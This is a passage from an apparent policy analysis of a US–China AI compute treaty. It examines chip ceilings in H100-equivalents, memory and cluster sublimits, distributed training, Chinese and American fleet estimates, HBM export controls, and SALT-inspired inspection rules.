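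A method called DiLoCo greatly reduces the traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for up to 500 steps, then sends out only the total change in its parameters. The system combines the changes from all sites, updates the shared model and sends it back. Rounding each number to 4 bits can shrink the messages further, to about 336 gigabytes each for a model of 671 billion parameters. A 25-gigabit link could send one in less than two minutes, so the link test in the MIRI definition wouldn't prevent this kind of training.

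Several groups have used such methods on sizeable models:

- Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, covers DiLoCoX, whose developers partly trained a 107-billion-parameter model on a network they had slowed to 1 gigabit a second.
- *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet links. On standard tests it was broadly competitive with models of similar size from single data centres.
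- A Google team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States on links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The method also accepts chips of different generations.

The Google team's paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), describes how to train on unequal chips without making sites wait for one another. A central program collects updates once enough sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single system that could drop failed chips and keep running did useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for 16 separate groups. The experiments with real chips used only thousands, so the results for 2.4 million are a prediction. They still suggest that companies have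 a commercial reason to improve these methods, with or without a treaty.

Epoch AI cites experiments in which splitting a training run across eight sites instead of one wasted about a third of the compute, and extends the trend to a sixfold loss at 10,000 sites. On the same crude assumption, a state that hid 100,000 H100-equivalents in 6,250 groups of 16 would get the results of about 18,000 in one place. At half their 8-bit speed, those 18,000 could do $10^{24}$ operations in about 15 hours, so the loss in efficiency is a weak protection against a state. Having to keep 6,250 sites secret, along with the technicians who visit them, is a stronger protection.

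Epoch AI was less worried about the near future. In December 2025 the largest internet-based training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Although their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. Its main doubt was whether volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips. But a government under the example ceiling would already have a million H100-equivalents and would only have to divert some of them.

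Scher and Thiergart had such a government in mind when they imagined 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites, and they judged even a 30 percent increase in cost affordable. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* replies that few organisations own that many chips and that each site would still be too big to hide. This is convincing for companies, whose purchases a government can track, but less so when the government itself is cheating. A site of 5,000 H100s is also smaller than those intelligence agencies can probably find and larger than those they may miss.

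Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because sites that only generate attempts don't need to exchange parameter changes with each other. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used more than 800 separate machines to help train a 32-billion-parameter model, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. Small groups of memory-rich chips are well suited to generating attempts, which is another reason to include memory in the cluster definition. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also recommends thresholds for both compute and memory.

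If the two thresholds proved too weak, the parties could lower them, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. The parties could instead restrict the links between groups of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports doubts about that approach, because researchers have already cut the bandwidth that training needs by a factor of about 100. But training and running a model differ in bandwidth by much more than that. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, each group of chips must exchange about 100 billion bytes a second in conventional training and about 1 million when the model answers users.

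They tested the idea on two small servers with two A100s each. Conventional training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while image generation, the most demanding of the permitted tasks, peaked at about 0.7 megabytes a second. DiLoCo cut the total data sent from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but they concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte a second would still prevent training from finishing in a reasonable time. At that rate, the 336-gigabyte message from the earlier example would take almost four days. The results are encouraging but preliminary, because the prototype was tiny and measured traffic with software on the owner's machines.

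A limit that strict would also take away some freedom to mix. An owner could no longer process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another. That split took about 13 gigabits a second in Moonshot AI's study, or 1,600 times the limit. Each group would need both kinds of chip.

### A share for the strongest chips

START I placed a sublimit on warheads carried by heavy land-based missiles. The heaviest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, and American planners feared that a few hundred SS-18s could destroy most American missiles in their silos. One attacking missile could destroy several on the other side, which gave both governments a reason to fire first. Limiting heavy missiles reduced that danger even if the total number of warheads stayed the same.

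By analogy, a treaty might let no more than 600,000 of a party's million H100-equivalents come from accelerators rated above 3. Of the chips in the earlier tables, this would cover the B300 and Rubin. The best argument for this sublimit is that strong chips are easier to hide. A secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 2,600 B300s drawing 3.7 megawatts, 10,000 H100s drawing 7 megawatts, or 67,000 H20s drawing 27 megawatts. Inspectors who look for deliveries and electricity use would have the most trouble detecting the B300s. Strong chips also need fewer connections to work on one model, so more of their peak speed is likely to be useful.

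However, well-connected weaker chips can do the same work. Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs counts as about 303 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 273 for a rack of 72 B300s. Small missiles couldn't replace heavy ones so easily, because the danger came from having many warheads on one target. Putting the same arithmetic in one B300 package doesn't make it more dangerous to a rival.

The share could even make concentration worse. An all-B300 fleet has 2.1 exabytes a second of memory bandwidth. If its owner had to replace two-fifths of it with H200s, keeping total compute the same, the bandwidth would rise to about 3.2 exabytes a second.

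This sublimit would be easy to check, since inspectors would need only each model's TPP and a count of the chips. But makers would design chips that fall just below the line, as Nvidia did for American export rules, or split what would have been one package into two chips. The line would also become outdated. A rating above 3 was exceptional when the H100 was new, but Nvidia's current products already exceed 3, so after a few years the sublimit would cover nearly everything American companies want to buy. If the parties' real concern is secret sites, a cluster limit addresses it more directly.

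### Stored chips, dies and memory stacks

A ceiling on installed chips doesn't limit chips in storage. A side with a million H100-equivalents installed could keep another million in a warehouse, then leave the treaty and double its fleet as fast as it could find servers and electricity.

The clause modelled on New START would prevent this, because it allows only 1,143,000 H100-equivalents in total, installed and stored. A side already at the installed limit could therefore add at most 143,000 from storage, an increase of 14 percent. If these were H100s, the chips alone would need about 100 megawatts, so the reserve would be useful only to a state with spare data-centre capacity, which negotiators could reasonably ask about too.

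A state could get around a limit on finished chips by storing parts. A processor begins as a die, a small rectangle of silicon, which a factory packages together with stacks of HBM. Suppose a side has $D$ spare dies and $S$ spare stacks, and each accelerator needs $d$ dies and $s$ stacks. It can complete at most

$$N = \min\left(\frac{D}{d},\ \frac{S}{s}\right)$$

accelerators. An H100 has one die and five working stacks. With 200,000 dies and 500,000 stacks, a side could complete 100,000 H100s, a tenth of the example ceiling, and would have 100,000 dies left over. Cutting the stacks to 250,000 would halve the number of H100s, however many dies the side had. Negotiators therefore don't need to limit both parts if they are sure which one is scarce. HBM would usually be the better choice, though it wouldn't restrain chips like the LPU, which use none.

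A limit on stored chips could catch stock that makers and operators hold anyway. Operators need spares, and chips spend time between the factory and the data centre. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output works out at about 220,000 H100-equivalents every three months. If three months' output were waiting for packaging, testing or delivery, it would on its own exceed the 143,000 that a side at its installed limit could store. The parties would have to allow for normal production or require each side to keep some of its installed allowance free. They would also have to decide who owns a chip that a factory has made for export.

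Loose parts are much harder to count than installed chips, since a stack of HBM is smaller than a postage stamp. The draft by Scher and colleagues calls for monitoring from the factories that make HBM and processor dies through packaging and assembly. It also treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and bans the salvage of components without permission. Without that ban, a party could declare old accelerators retired and keep their memory for new ones. These measures would not reveal parts that a party had put aside before monitoring began, so the parties would also need to declare their initial stocks, and some doubt about the accuracy of those declarations would remain.

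### When a sublimit is redundant

Each added sublimit reduces the freedom to mix. With only the ceiling, a state could fill its whole allowance with any one of the nine chip types in the memory table above. A bandwidth sublimit of 6 exabytes a second would leave six of those types, and adding a capacity sublimit of 150 petabytes would leave four, all made by Nvidia. If the parties also limited the strongest chips to 600,000 H100-equivalents, that would rule out fleets made up entirely of B300s or Rubins, leaving a choice between all H100s, all H200s and any mixture that met every limit.

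Before adding a sublimit, negotiators should therefore check that it does something the others don't. They can extend the calculation for extreme fleets. Let each chip of type $i$ have $m_i$ of the property they want to limit, use $f_i$ of the ceiling $F$, and use $c_{ij}$ of each other sublimit $L_j$. They then find the fleet that solves

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i n_i m_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i f_i \le F,\quad \sum_i n_i c_{ij} \le L_j,\quad n_i \ge 0$$

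If the maximum is no higher than the proposed sublimit, no permitted fleet can exceed it, and the sublimit is redundant. An ordinary spreadsheet can do the calculation. The best fleet never needs more types of chip than there are limits, which is why it had one type under the ceiling alone and two under the ceiling and the memory sublimit.

For example, with a bandwidth sublimit of 6 exabytes a second in place, a fleet can have at most about 300 petabytes of memory. Negotiators could drop any capacity sublimit above that figure, but one of 150 petabytes would still constrain fleets. With the 150-petabyte sublimit in place instead, bandwidth from HBM chips can reach only 7.2 exabytes a second, so a bandwidth sublimit of 8 would be redundant today, but not if someone built the chip with Rubin's memory and little arithmetic. The parties should therefore repeat the test whenever makers announce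 new chips.

They should also run it separately for each party, because the two can't get the same chips. A sublimit that is redundant for one party may heavily restrict the other, so dropping it is safe only if it is redundant for both.

The calculation can't show whether a sublimit is worth having. The limit on the strongest chips' share passes the test, since it forbids an all-Rubin fleet that the other limits allow, but it isn't worth having because the fleets it forbids are hardly more dangerous than those it permits.

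### A minimal set and a stricter one

| Sublimit | Minimal set | Stricter set |
|---|---|---|
| Memory outside the processor | 6 exabytes a second | 6 exabytes a second and 150 petabytes |
| Accelerators that keep the model in SRAM | None | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Largest unmonitored cluster | 1,000 H100-equivalents or 80,000 gigabytes | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes |
| Strongest chips | None | None |
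| Installed and stored chips together | 1,143,000 H100-equivalents, finished chips only | The same total, including chips that a side could complete from spare parts |

The figures fit the example ceiling and today's chips, so negotiators would have to set their own. The minimal set deals with the largest known concentration, the all-H20 fleet, and with the simplest form of breakout. Its cluster limit is near the smallest size that inspectors have some chance of finding, and it keeps the draft agreement's ratio of 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent.

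It would still let a state fill its whole ceiling with LPUs, have up to 300 petabytes of memory in other fleets, or store any number of dies and HBM stacks. An unmonitored cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half its 8-bit speed could also do $10^{24}$ operations in about 12 days. That would be unacceptable in an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which bans training runs above that size. It matters much less if the two sides only want to stay level with each other, because 1,000 H100-equivalents is 0.1% of what each may own.

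The stricter set closes or narrows those openings but leaves others. A determined state could still train across thousands of small sites, and parts it hid before signing might never be found. The stricter set would also limit the freedom to mix chips much more, since a fleet of only Ascend 950PRs could use just 59 percent of the ceiling even though it has less bandwidth than a fleet of H100s. The minimal set is the better starting point for an agreement whose purpose is parity between different fleets. If LPUs became common, the parties could add the limit on SRAM accelerators first, because it would barely restrict fleets that don't depend on them.

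## Testing a draft clause on Chinese and American fleets

Chinese and American fleets both contain several types of chips. China has Huawei chips, older Nvidia chips and smuggled newer ones, while American companies have several generations of chips from Nvidia, Google and others. To test a clause on these fleets, negotiators would need to know roughly how much computing power each country has, how fast it can add more, and how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China can get.

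### What each country already has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
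| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The first three rows, which total about 1.8 million, are inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It assumes that more of them were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million more from legal imports and Chinese makers, so its total for China would be around 1.9 million. The two totals aren't independent, because Zakaria took many of his figures for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI.

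In a companion article on ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because his total depends on the share of China's chips running at any moment. He assumed 20 percent, from a plausible range of 10 to 30 percent, and each percentage point changes the total by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents. A reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the speech meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s.

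The American fleet is much larger than the Chinese one. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Zakaria cites a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, which would put about 14 million in the United States. The American share is similar when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though some of their data centres are abroad.

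Those totals are already out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If the United States gets its usual share, its fleet will reach about 30 million by the end of the year, not counting new chips from Google and Amazon. China's fleet would reach about 3 million, counting the chips already in the country and this year's Chinese output. These rough estimates give a ratio of 10 to 1, within the range of 9 to 1 to 12 to 1 in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026).

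### What China can make and import

Epoch AI divides its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, 1.5 million chips, by the memory each type needs.

| Chip | Number | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
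| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) gives an even lower share, under 1 percent of what Huawei's American competitors produce, but counts only the 750,000 newest chips. Other Chinese makers add a little. Cambricon hoped to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Those chips would be worth about 130,000 H100-equivalents if they matched the average rating of the Cambricon chips in Zakaria's count.

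Even past output is in dispute. The Trump administration said in 2025 that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. The gap equals several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, or up to half of the example ceiling.

China has enough factory capacity for processors but is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis calculated that millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, while the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have advanced capacity of about 60,000 in 2026. Chinese companies bought some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year.

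CXMT is only beginning to make HBM. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October, says the company planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent type, within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of the chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume and that XMC's production line has no confirmed output.

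This makes the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look optimistic for 2026. But The Decoder reported a separate SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make 2 million stacks this year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei also designs its own HBM and hasn't said who makes it, so supply could be larger than news reports suggest. Output should rise quickly in any case. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.

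Imports have been even harder to predict. The United States began to license sales of Nvidia's H200 in January and eventually approved ten Chinese buyers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express) reports that several companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter. Nvidia then stopped its licensed shipments to China without giving a reason, as *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported on 18 November.

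Those 600,000 H200s would fill 60 percent of the example ceiling. They would also add 85 petabytes of memory, so a decision by Chinese customs officials could change China's position under a treaty more than six months of Huawei's output would.

### Filling the ceiling twice

A simple version of the clause might read:

> Each Party's accelerators shall not exceed 1,000,000 H100-equivalents or carry more than 150 petabytes of memory outside the processor. Each Party may determine the composition of its fleet.

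Suppose first that only the one-million ceiling applies, and that China fills it with Ascend 910Cs and the United States with B300s. The highest-TPP rule determines how much each chip counts toward the ceiling.

| | China, all 910C | United States, all B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,266,000 | 263,000 |
| Memory per chip | 128 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory in the fleet | 162 petabytes | 76 petabytes |
| Memory bandwidth in the fleet | 4.1 exabytes a second | 2.1 exabytes a second |
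| Power for the chips | At least 700 megawatts | 370 megawatts |

Each 910C has less than half the memory of a B300, but China needs almost five times as many chips to reach the ceiling. Its fleet therefore has about twice the memory and bandwidth of the American fleet. If the parties rated chips by their 16-bit speed instead, the United States could have 395,000 B300s, with 114 petabytes of memory and 3.2 exabytes a second of bandwidth, and China would still have more of both.

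The power figure for China assumes that a 910C is as efficient as an H100, which is generous for a chip made with an older process. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips. On that basis, China would need at least 1.4 gigawatts for its fleet and the United States about 0.7.

China's fleet would probably cost more too. Epoch AI assumes prices of around $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, a full fleet of 950DTs would cost about $40 billion and a full fleet of B300s about $10.5 billion. Both chips cost the same per unit of bandwidth, so the extra money would buy proportionally more bandwidth, which would be useful if China mainly wanted to run models.

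China is unlikely ever to own the 1,266,000 Huawei 910Cs that would fill the ceiling. Zakaria counts 650,000 by the end of 2025, and the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would bring the total to 1,080,000. Huawei would then have little suitable memory left to build more, so China would have to fill the remaining 15 percent of the ceiling with other chips.

### Adding the memory sublimit

The 150-petabyte sublimit cuts the all-910C fleet to 1,172,000 chips, or 93 percent of the compute ceiling. It has no effect on the American fleet, which is halfway to the sublimit. Raising the sublimit to 200 petabytes would let the all-910C fleet reach the compute ceiling, but other Chinese fleets would still exceed the sublimit.

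| Fleet | Memory if full | Share of the ceiling it can use with 150 petabytes | Share with 200 petabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 910C | 162 petabytes | 93% | 100% |
| Huawei's 2026 mix, scaled up | 206 petabytes | 73% | 97% |
| All 950PR | 253 petabytes | 59% | 79% |
| All B300 | 76 petabytes | 100% | 100% |

The second row uses the chips in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output, including the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. This row is the best guide to what China could add. Less than half of its memory would be HBM if Epoch AI is right that the 950PR uses no HBM.

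The sublimit is strictest on the 950PR, whose memory is slow and may include no HBM. China could fairly object that the United States first denied it fast memory and then wanted to limit the slow memory China used instead.

A sublimit that counted only HBM would answer this objection, but the parties would first have to agree on what memory the 950PR contains. Epoch AI infers from the chip's bandwidth and a purported photograph that it uses a cheaper memory instead of HBM. Tom's Hardware says Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which is built on the 950PR, carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. Depending on which is right, a full fleet would contain either no HBM or 221 petabytes of it. Inspectors could settle the question by opening a few chips.

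The question does not arise under the minimal set's 6-exabyte bandwidth sublimit, and even a full fleet of Huawei's 2026 mix would stay below that sublimit. Considering only new chips, the sublimit looks fair to both China and the United States.

### The chips China has already bought

China's existing fleet is a harder test because it includes about 1.5 million H20s. The table uses Zakaria's estimated counts for the four groups of legally bought and Chinese-made chips with the most total computing power.

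| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Memory (petabytes) | Bandwidth (exabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 144 | 6.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 83 | 2.1 |
| Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 38 | not included |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2,861,000 | 1,041,000 | 274 | at least 8.5 |

The H20s use less than a quarter of the ceiling but nearly all of either sublimit. If China kept its 910Cs and H800s, a limit of 6 exabytes a second would leave room for at most about 880,000 H20s, before counting the 910Bs. China would have to retire at least 600,000 H20s, which it bought legally and which Nvidia designed to satisfy American rules.

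American negotiators could reply that the sublimit was meant to prevent this concentration. An all-H20 fleet is a practical concern because China already owns over a fifth of the chips it would need. But a limit that made China scrap legally bought chips in the first year, while American companies scrapped none to meet it, would be hard to present as neutral. The parties could start the bandwidth limit at 9 or 10 exabytes a second and lower it to 6 over several years as the H20s wear out.

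### Whether China could fill a higher ceiling

To meet the example ceiling of 1 million H100-equivalents, China would have to retire about two-thirds of its estimated 3 million, and the United States about 97 percent of its 30 million. Nvidia makes 1 million roughly every 16 days. A ceiling that low is useful for arithmetic, but neither government has shown any interest in cuts on that scale. Higher ceilings better show what equality would require.

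| Equal ceiling, in H100-equivalents | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Retires two-thirds of its fleet | Retires 97 percent |
| 3 million | Keeps its fleet | Retires 90 percent |
| 10 million | Could add 7 million, or eight years of Huawei's 2026 output | Retires two-thirds |
| 30 million | Could add 27 million, or about 31 years of it | Keeps its fleet |

If the ceiling is below about 3 million H100-equivalents, the right to mix has real value for China because it already owns the chips to use it. At a ceiling of 10 million, China would have a right to 7 million H100-equivalents that it couldn't yet build or buy. At 30 million, the right would be almost entirely nominal because China couldn't obtain any of the fleets it would be free to choose among.

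Production won't stay at the 2026 level. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would approach a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about as many as it makes now with foreign memory. In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory makers would start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. China could then fill a ceiling of 10 million within months. So a ceiling that looks unreachable when the parties sign could become a real limit before a ten-year treaty ended.

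### Easing the memory controls in exchange for limits

Selling China more HBM is the most direct way to make a high ceiling usable. Wccftech reports that Beijing is already pressing for looser rules, though a hardware news site is a weak source on diplomacy. To go from 3 million to 10 million H100-equivalents with 96-gigabyte 950DTs, China would need about 1,300 petabytes of HBM. That is nearly 60 times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese makers in 2026.

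The best argument for easing the controls is that under a treaty, more HBM would help China enlarge its fleet only until it reached the ceiling, whereas without a treaty every additional stack helps. Epoch AI's calculations also suggest that more memory alone wouldn't let China match the United States. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

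Legal sales would also make China's fleet easier to count, because the three big HBM makers could report every stack they sold. Epoch AI currently has to estimate smuggling from unusual revenue at two distributors. Chinese chipmakers would have less reason to smuggle, since memory bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to The Standard. The concession is worth more now than it will be later. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

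The case against a treaty starts with the export controls, which already hold Huawei to a few percent of Nvidia's output without any American concession. Under a treaty, Washington would give up that advantage and accept a limit on its own fleet in exchange for a Chinese promise to stay under a ceiling that China couldn't soon reach anyway.

Sellers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also can't take it back or control how it is used after the sale. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM stacks in the last months before the controls, and a state that planned to leave the treaty could do the same with licensed supplies. Bresnick argues that Beijing will accept American technology and keep building its own industry whatever Washington does, so easing the controls wouldn't create lasting dependence. He sees the controls as a way to delay China's military use of AI and give the Pentagon time. Just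 Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* makes a similar point about finished chips, comparing them to generators, whose maker has no say over what they power after the sale.

Finally, HBM is in short supply. SK Hynix told investors this autumn that demand far exceeded supply. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes about half of the world's output, so large sales to China would leave less for American chips.

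On these figures, Washington should ease its export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only if the agreed ceiling is well above the compute China already has. Even then, it could license HBM in yearly instalments, each matched to a declared number of new chips, and stop if inspectors lost access. Stopping wouldn't recover memory already delivered, but the yearly instalments would limit the amount at risk to about a year's supply.

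American negotiators could instead offer finished chips, which are easier to count than loose memory, but the H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing isn't eager for them. Just Security prefers renting out computing power, because the owner can later cut off access. But The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports an American interim rule of 16 November intended to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

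### Equal or unequal ceilings

An equal ceiling of 30 million has a problem that American critics also saw in the 1974 Vladivostok agreement. Leon Sloss, a State Department official, described their objections in *SALT Two* (Sloss, 1978). The agreement allowed each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, so the Soviet Union would have to give up only about 150, while the United States could add about 250. Critics said this would push the United States to build weapons it didn't otherwise want, just to keep up. The limit of 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles also appeared to fit existing American plans, including ten new Trident submarines.

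The other objections he lists include haste, the lack of any limit on the weight missiles could carry, and the postponement of cuts until the 1980s. Sloss himself pointed out that the United States would have to spend money to reach its total while the Soviet Union could save money by cutting back, and that Congress would probably resist.

For chips, China would be the side with room to build. A ceiling of 30 million would let American companies keep everything they had and allow China to grow its fleet tenfold. Chinese officials could cite the treaty when they asked for more factories. A lower ceiling would avoid this, but only by making American companies give up a large part of their fleet.

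Sloss also reported that supporters of the agreement thought the Soviet Union would probably have pulled ahead in both totals by 1986 without it. They also argued that fixed limits made it easier for each government to plan without assuming the worst about the other's numbers. China's equivalent fear is growth in the American chip fleet. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 alone, so even a ceiling of 30 million would greatly restrain the United States.

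He also suggested that equal numbers would grant the Soviet Union parity in multiple-warhead missiles years before it achieved it, and that because this parity had political value in itself, Moscow might then build more slowly. The suggestion fits China well, since Beijing might also accept equal status and take its time filling the allowance. But this was speculation even in 1974, and China has commercial reasons to want more chips, while the Soviet Union had no such reasons to want more missiles.

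One group of critics doubted that the agreement would curb or stimulate the arms race. That may be the most accurate view of a high chip ceiling in its first few years, since HBM supply would determine the size of China's fleet regardless of the treaty.

AI Frontiers rejects equality as a goal and argues that American policy should protect a lead in total computing power, because a larger total supports more research, serves more customers and gives Washington more influence over how the world uses AI. It criticises rules that only keep China a generation behind, since enough older chips can make up for their lower quality. The January rule capped H200 sales to China at half the number sold in the United States, which could still have allowed up to 2 million.

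Under the article's proposal, American companies could instead sell chips about as good as China's own, in numbers that kept the American lead at 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants at least 10 to 1 and would halt exports whenever the ratio fell below that.

This argument supports the way a freedom-to-mix clause counts chips but weighs against an equal limit. Both the clause and the American ratio add up a country's total computing power and give less weight to the quality of any one chip. But the ratio is an export rule that doesn't limit the American fleet. If American companies doubled their computing power, they could also sell more to China, so both fleets could grow indefinitely.

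A treaty could turn the ratio into two ceilings, for example 30 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 3 million for China. Each country could keep its present fleet and choose its own mix, and the United States wouldn't have to sell any HBM. China could fill its allowance, so the freedom to choose its chips would matter to it immediately.

The bargain would also benefit China, because the unequal ceilings would keep the American lead from growing past 10 to 1. Without them, the lead would grow far larger if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, since Nvidia would still be making about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028.

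Beijing would still have good reason to refuse. The treaty would put China's inferiority in writing, and if Chinese memory production took off by 2030, a ceiling of 3 million would keep China from deploying many of the chips it could make. Estimates of China's starting fleet are also poor. AI Frontiers warns that a mistake in measuring it would last for years, because the chips stay in use that long. If China actually had 2 million chips, it could expand its fleet by half under the ceiling, but if it had 4 million, it would have to scrap a quarter of them.

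An equal ceiling of around 3 million H100-equivalents would be the simplest way to apply freedom to mix, but American companies would have to retire nine-tenths of their fleet. Unequal ceilings for a fixed term look more attainable, like those Washington and Moscow accepted for five years in 1972. For Beijing to accept them, the treaty would probably need a schedule for narrowing the gap. If China's ceiling rose by a million H100-equivalents a year, about what Huawei can make, it would reach 8 million after five years, and the American lead would fall to less than 4 to 1.

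## Counting and inspecting a mixed fleet

Whatever ceilings the two governments chose, each would want to check that the other complied. If a treaty limited a single kind of chip, inspectors would only have to count chips. Under freedom to mix, they would also have to identify each chip's model. A hall with 100,000 accelerators counts as 15,000 H100-equivalents toward the ceiling if they are H20s and 380,000 if they are B300s.

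### Declaring types

Each party would start by listing every accelerator model it owns or makes, along with the model's exchange-rate figure, its memory capacity and bandwidth, and the features inspectors can use to recognise it. SALT II needed a similar list. Its text, available on the American Presidency Project, gives both countries' names for each missile, so that nobody could later dispute that the Soviet RS-20 was what Americans called the SS-18.

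The list should depend on a chip's performance, not on how its maker markets it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) told American regulators that the problem of distinguishing data-centre AI chips from consumer versions is "to some extent intractable".

SALT II's negotiators also had to deal with missiles whose warheads nobody could count from a satellite, so they adopted a type rule. If either side had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted towards the multiple-warhead limits, whatever it held. The Soviet SS-19 had flown with one warhead and with several, so all its launchers counted. Every land-based launcher in two Soviet areas named in the treaty, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, also counted.

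For chips, the rule might read:

> Every accelerator counts at the highest performance its type can reach, whether or not its owner has switched some functions off.

Inspectors would then not have to check settings that an owner could change after the inspection. But an honest party's count would include performance it doesn't use. If the parties treated both versions of the B300 as one type, 100,000 of the slower server version would count as 380,000 H100-equivalents instead of 342,000. The H20 is a much harder case, because Nvidia based it on the same Hopper design as the H100. If those two chips counted as one type, China's estimated 1,495,000 H20s would use 1,495,000 H100-equivalents of its ceiling instead of 224,000.

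Under SALT II, an aircraft that resembled a heavy bomber didn't count as one if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it couldn't do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union had to give 31 of its tanker aircraft such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

A chip could similarly get its own, lower rating if a permanent physical difference kept it from doing more. The Ascend 950PR would qualify for a lower bandwidth figure than the 950DT because its memory is slower. The H20 would qualify if Nvidia permanently disabled its inactive circuits at the factory, but not if only firmware kept them off. Inspectors would have to open a few chips in a laboratory to confirm such differences, whereas those on a bomber could be seen by satellite. An owner would get no credit for merely running chips below full speed, but that seems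 an acceptable drawback for a rule that inspectors can apply.

### Declaring sites and stocks

The parties would then declare how many chips of each type they had at every data centre, warehouse, repair shop and factory. SALT II counted weapons in storage and under repair as well as those in service, and it counted most new weapons once they left the assembly plant. The parties could likewise count each chip once it left its packaging and testing plant.

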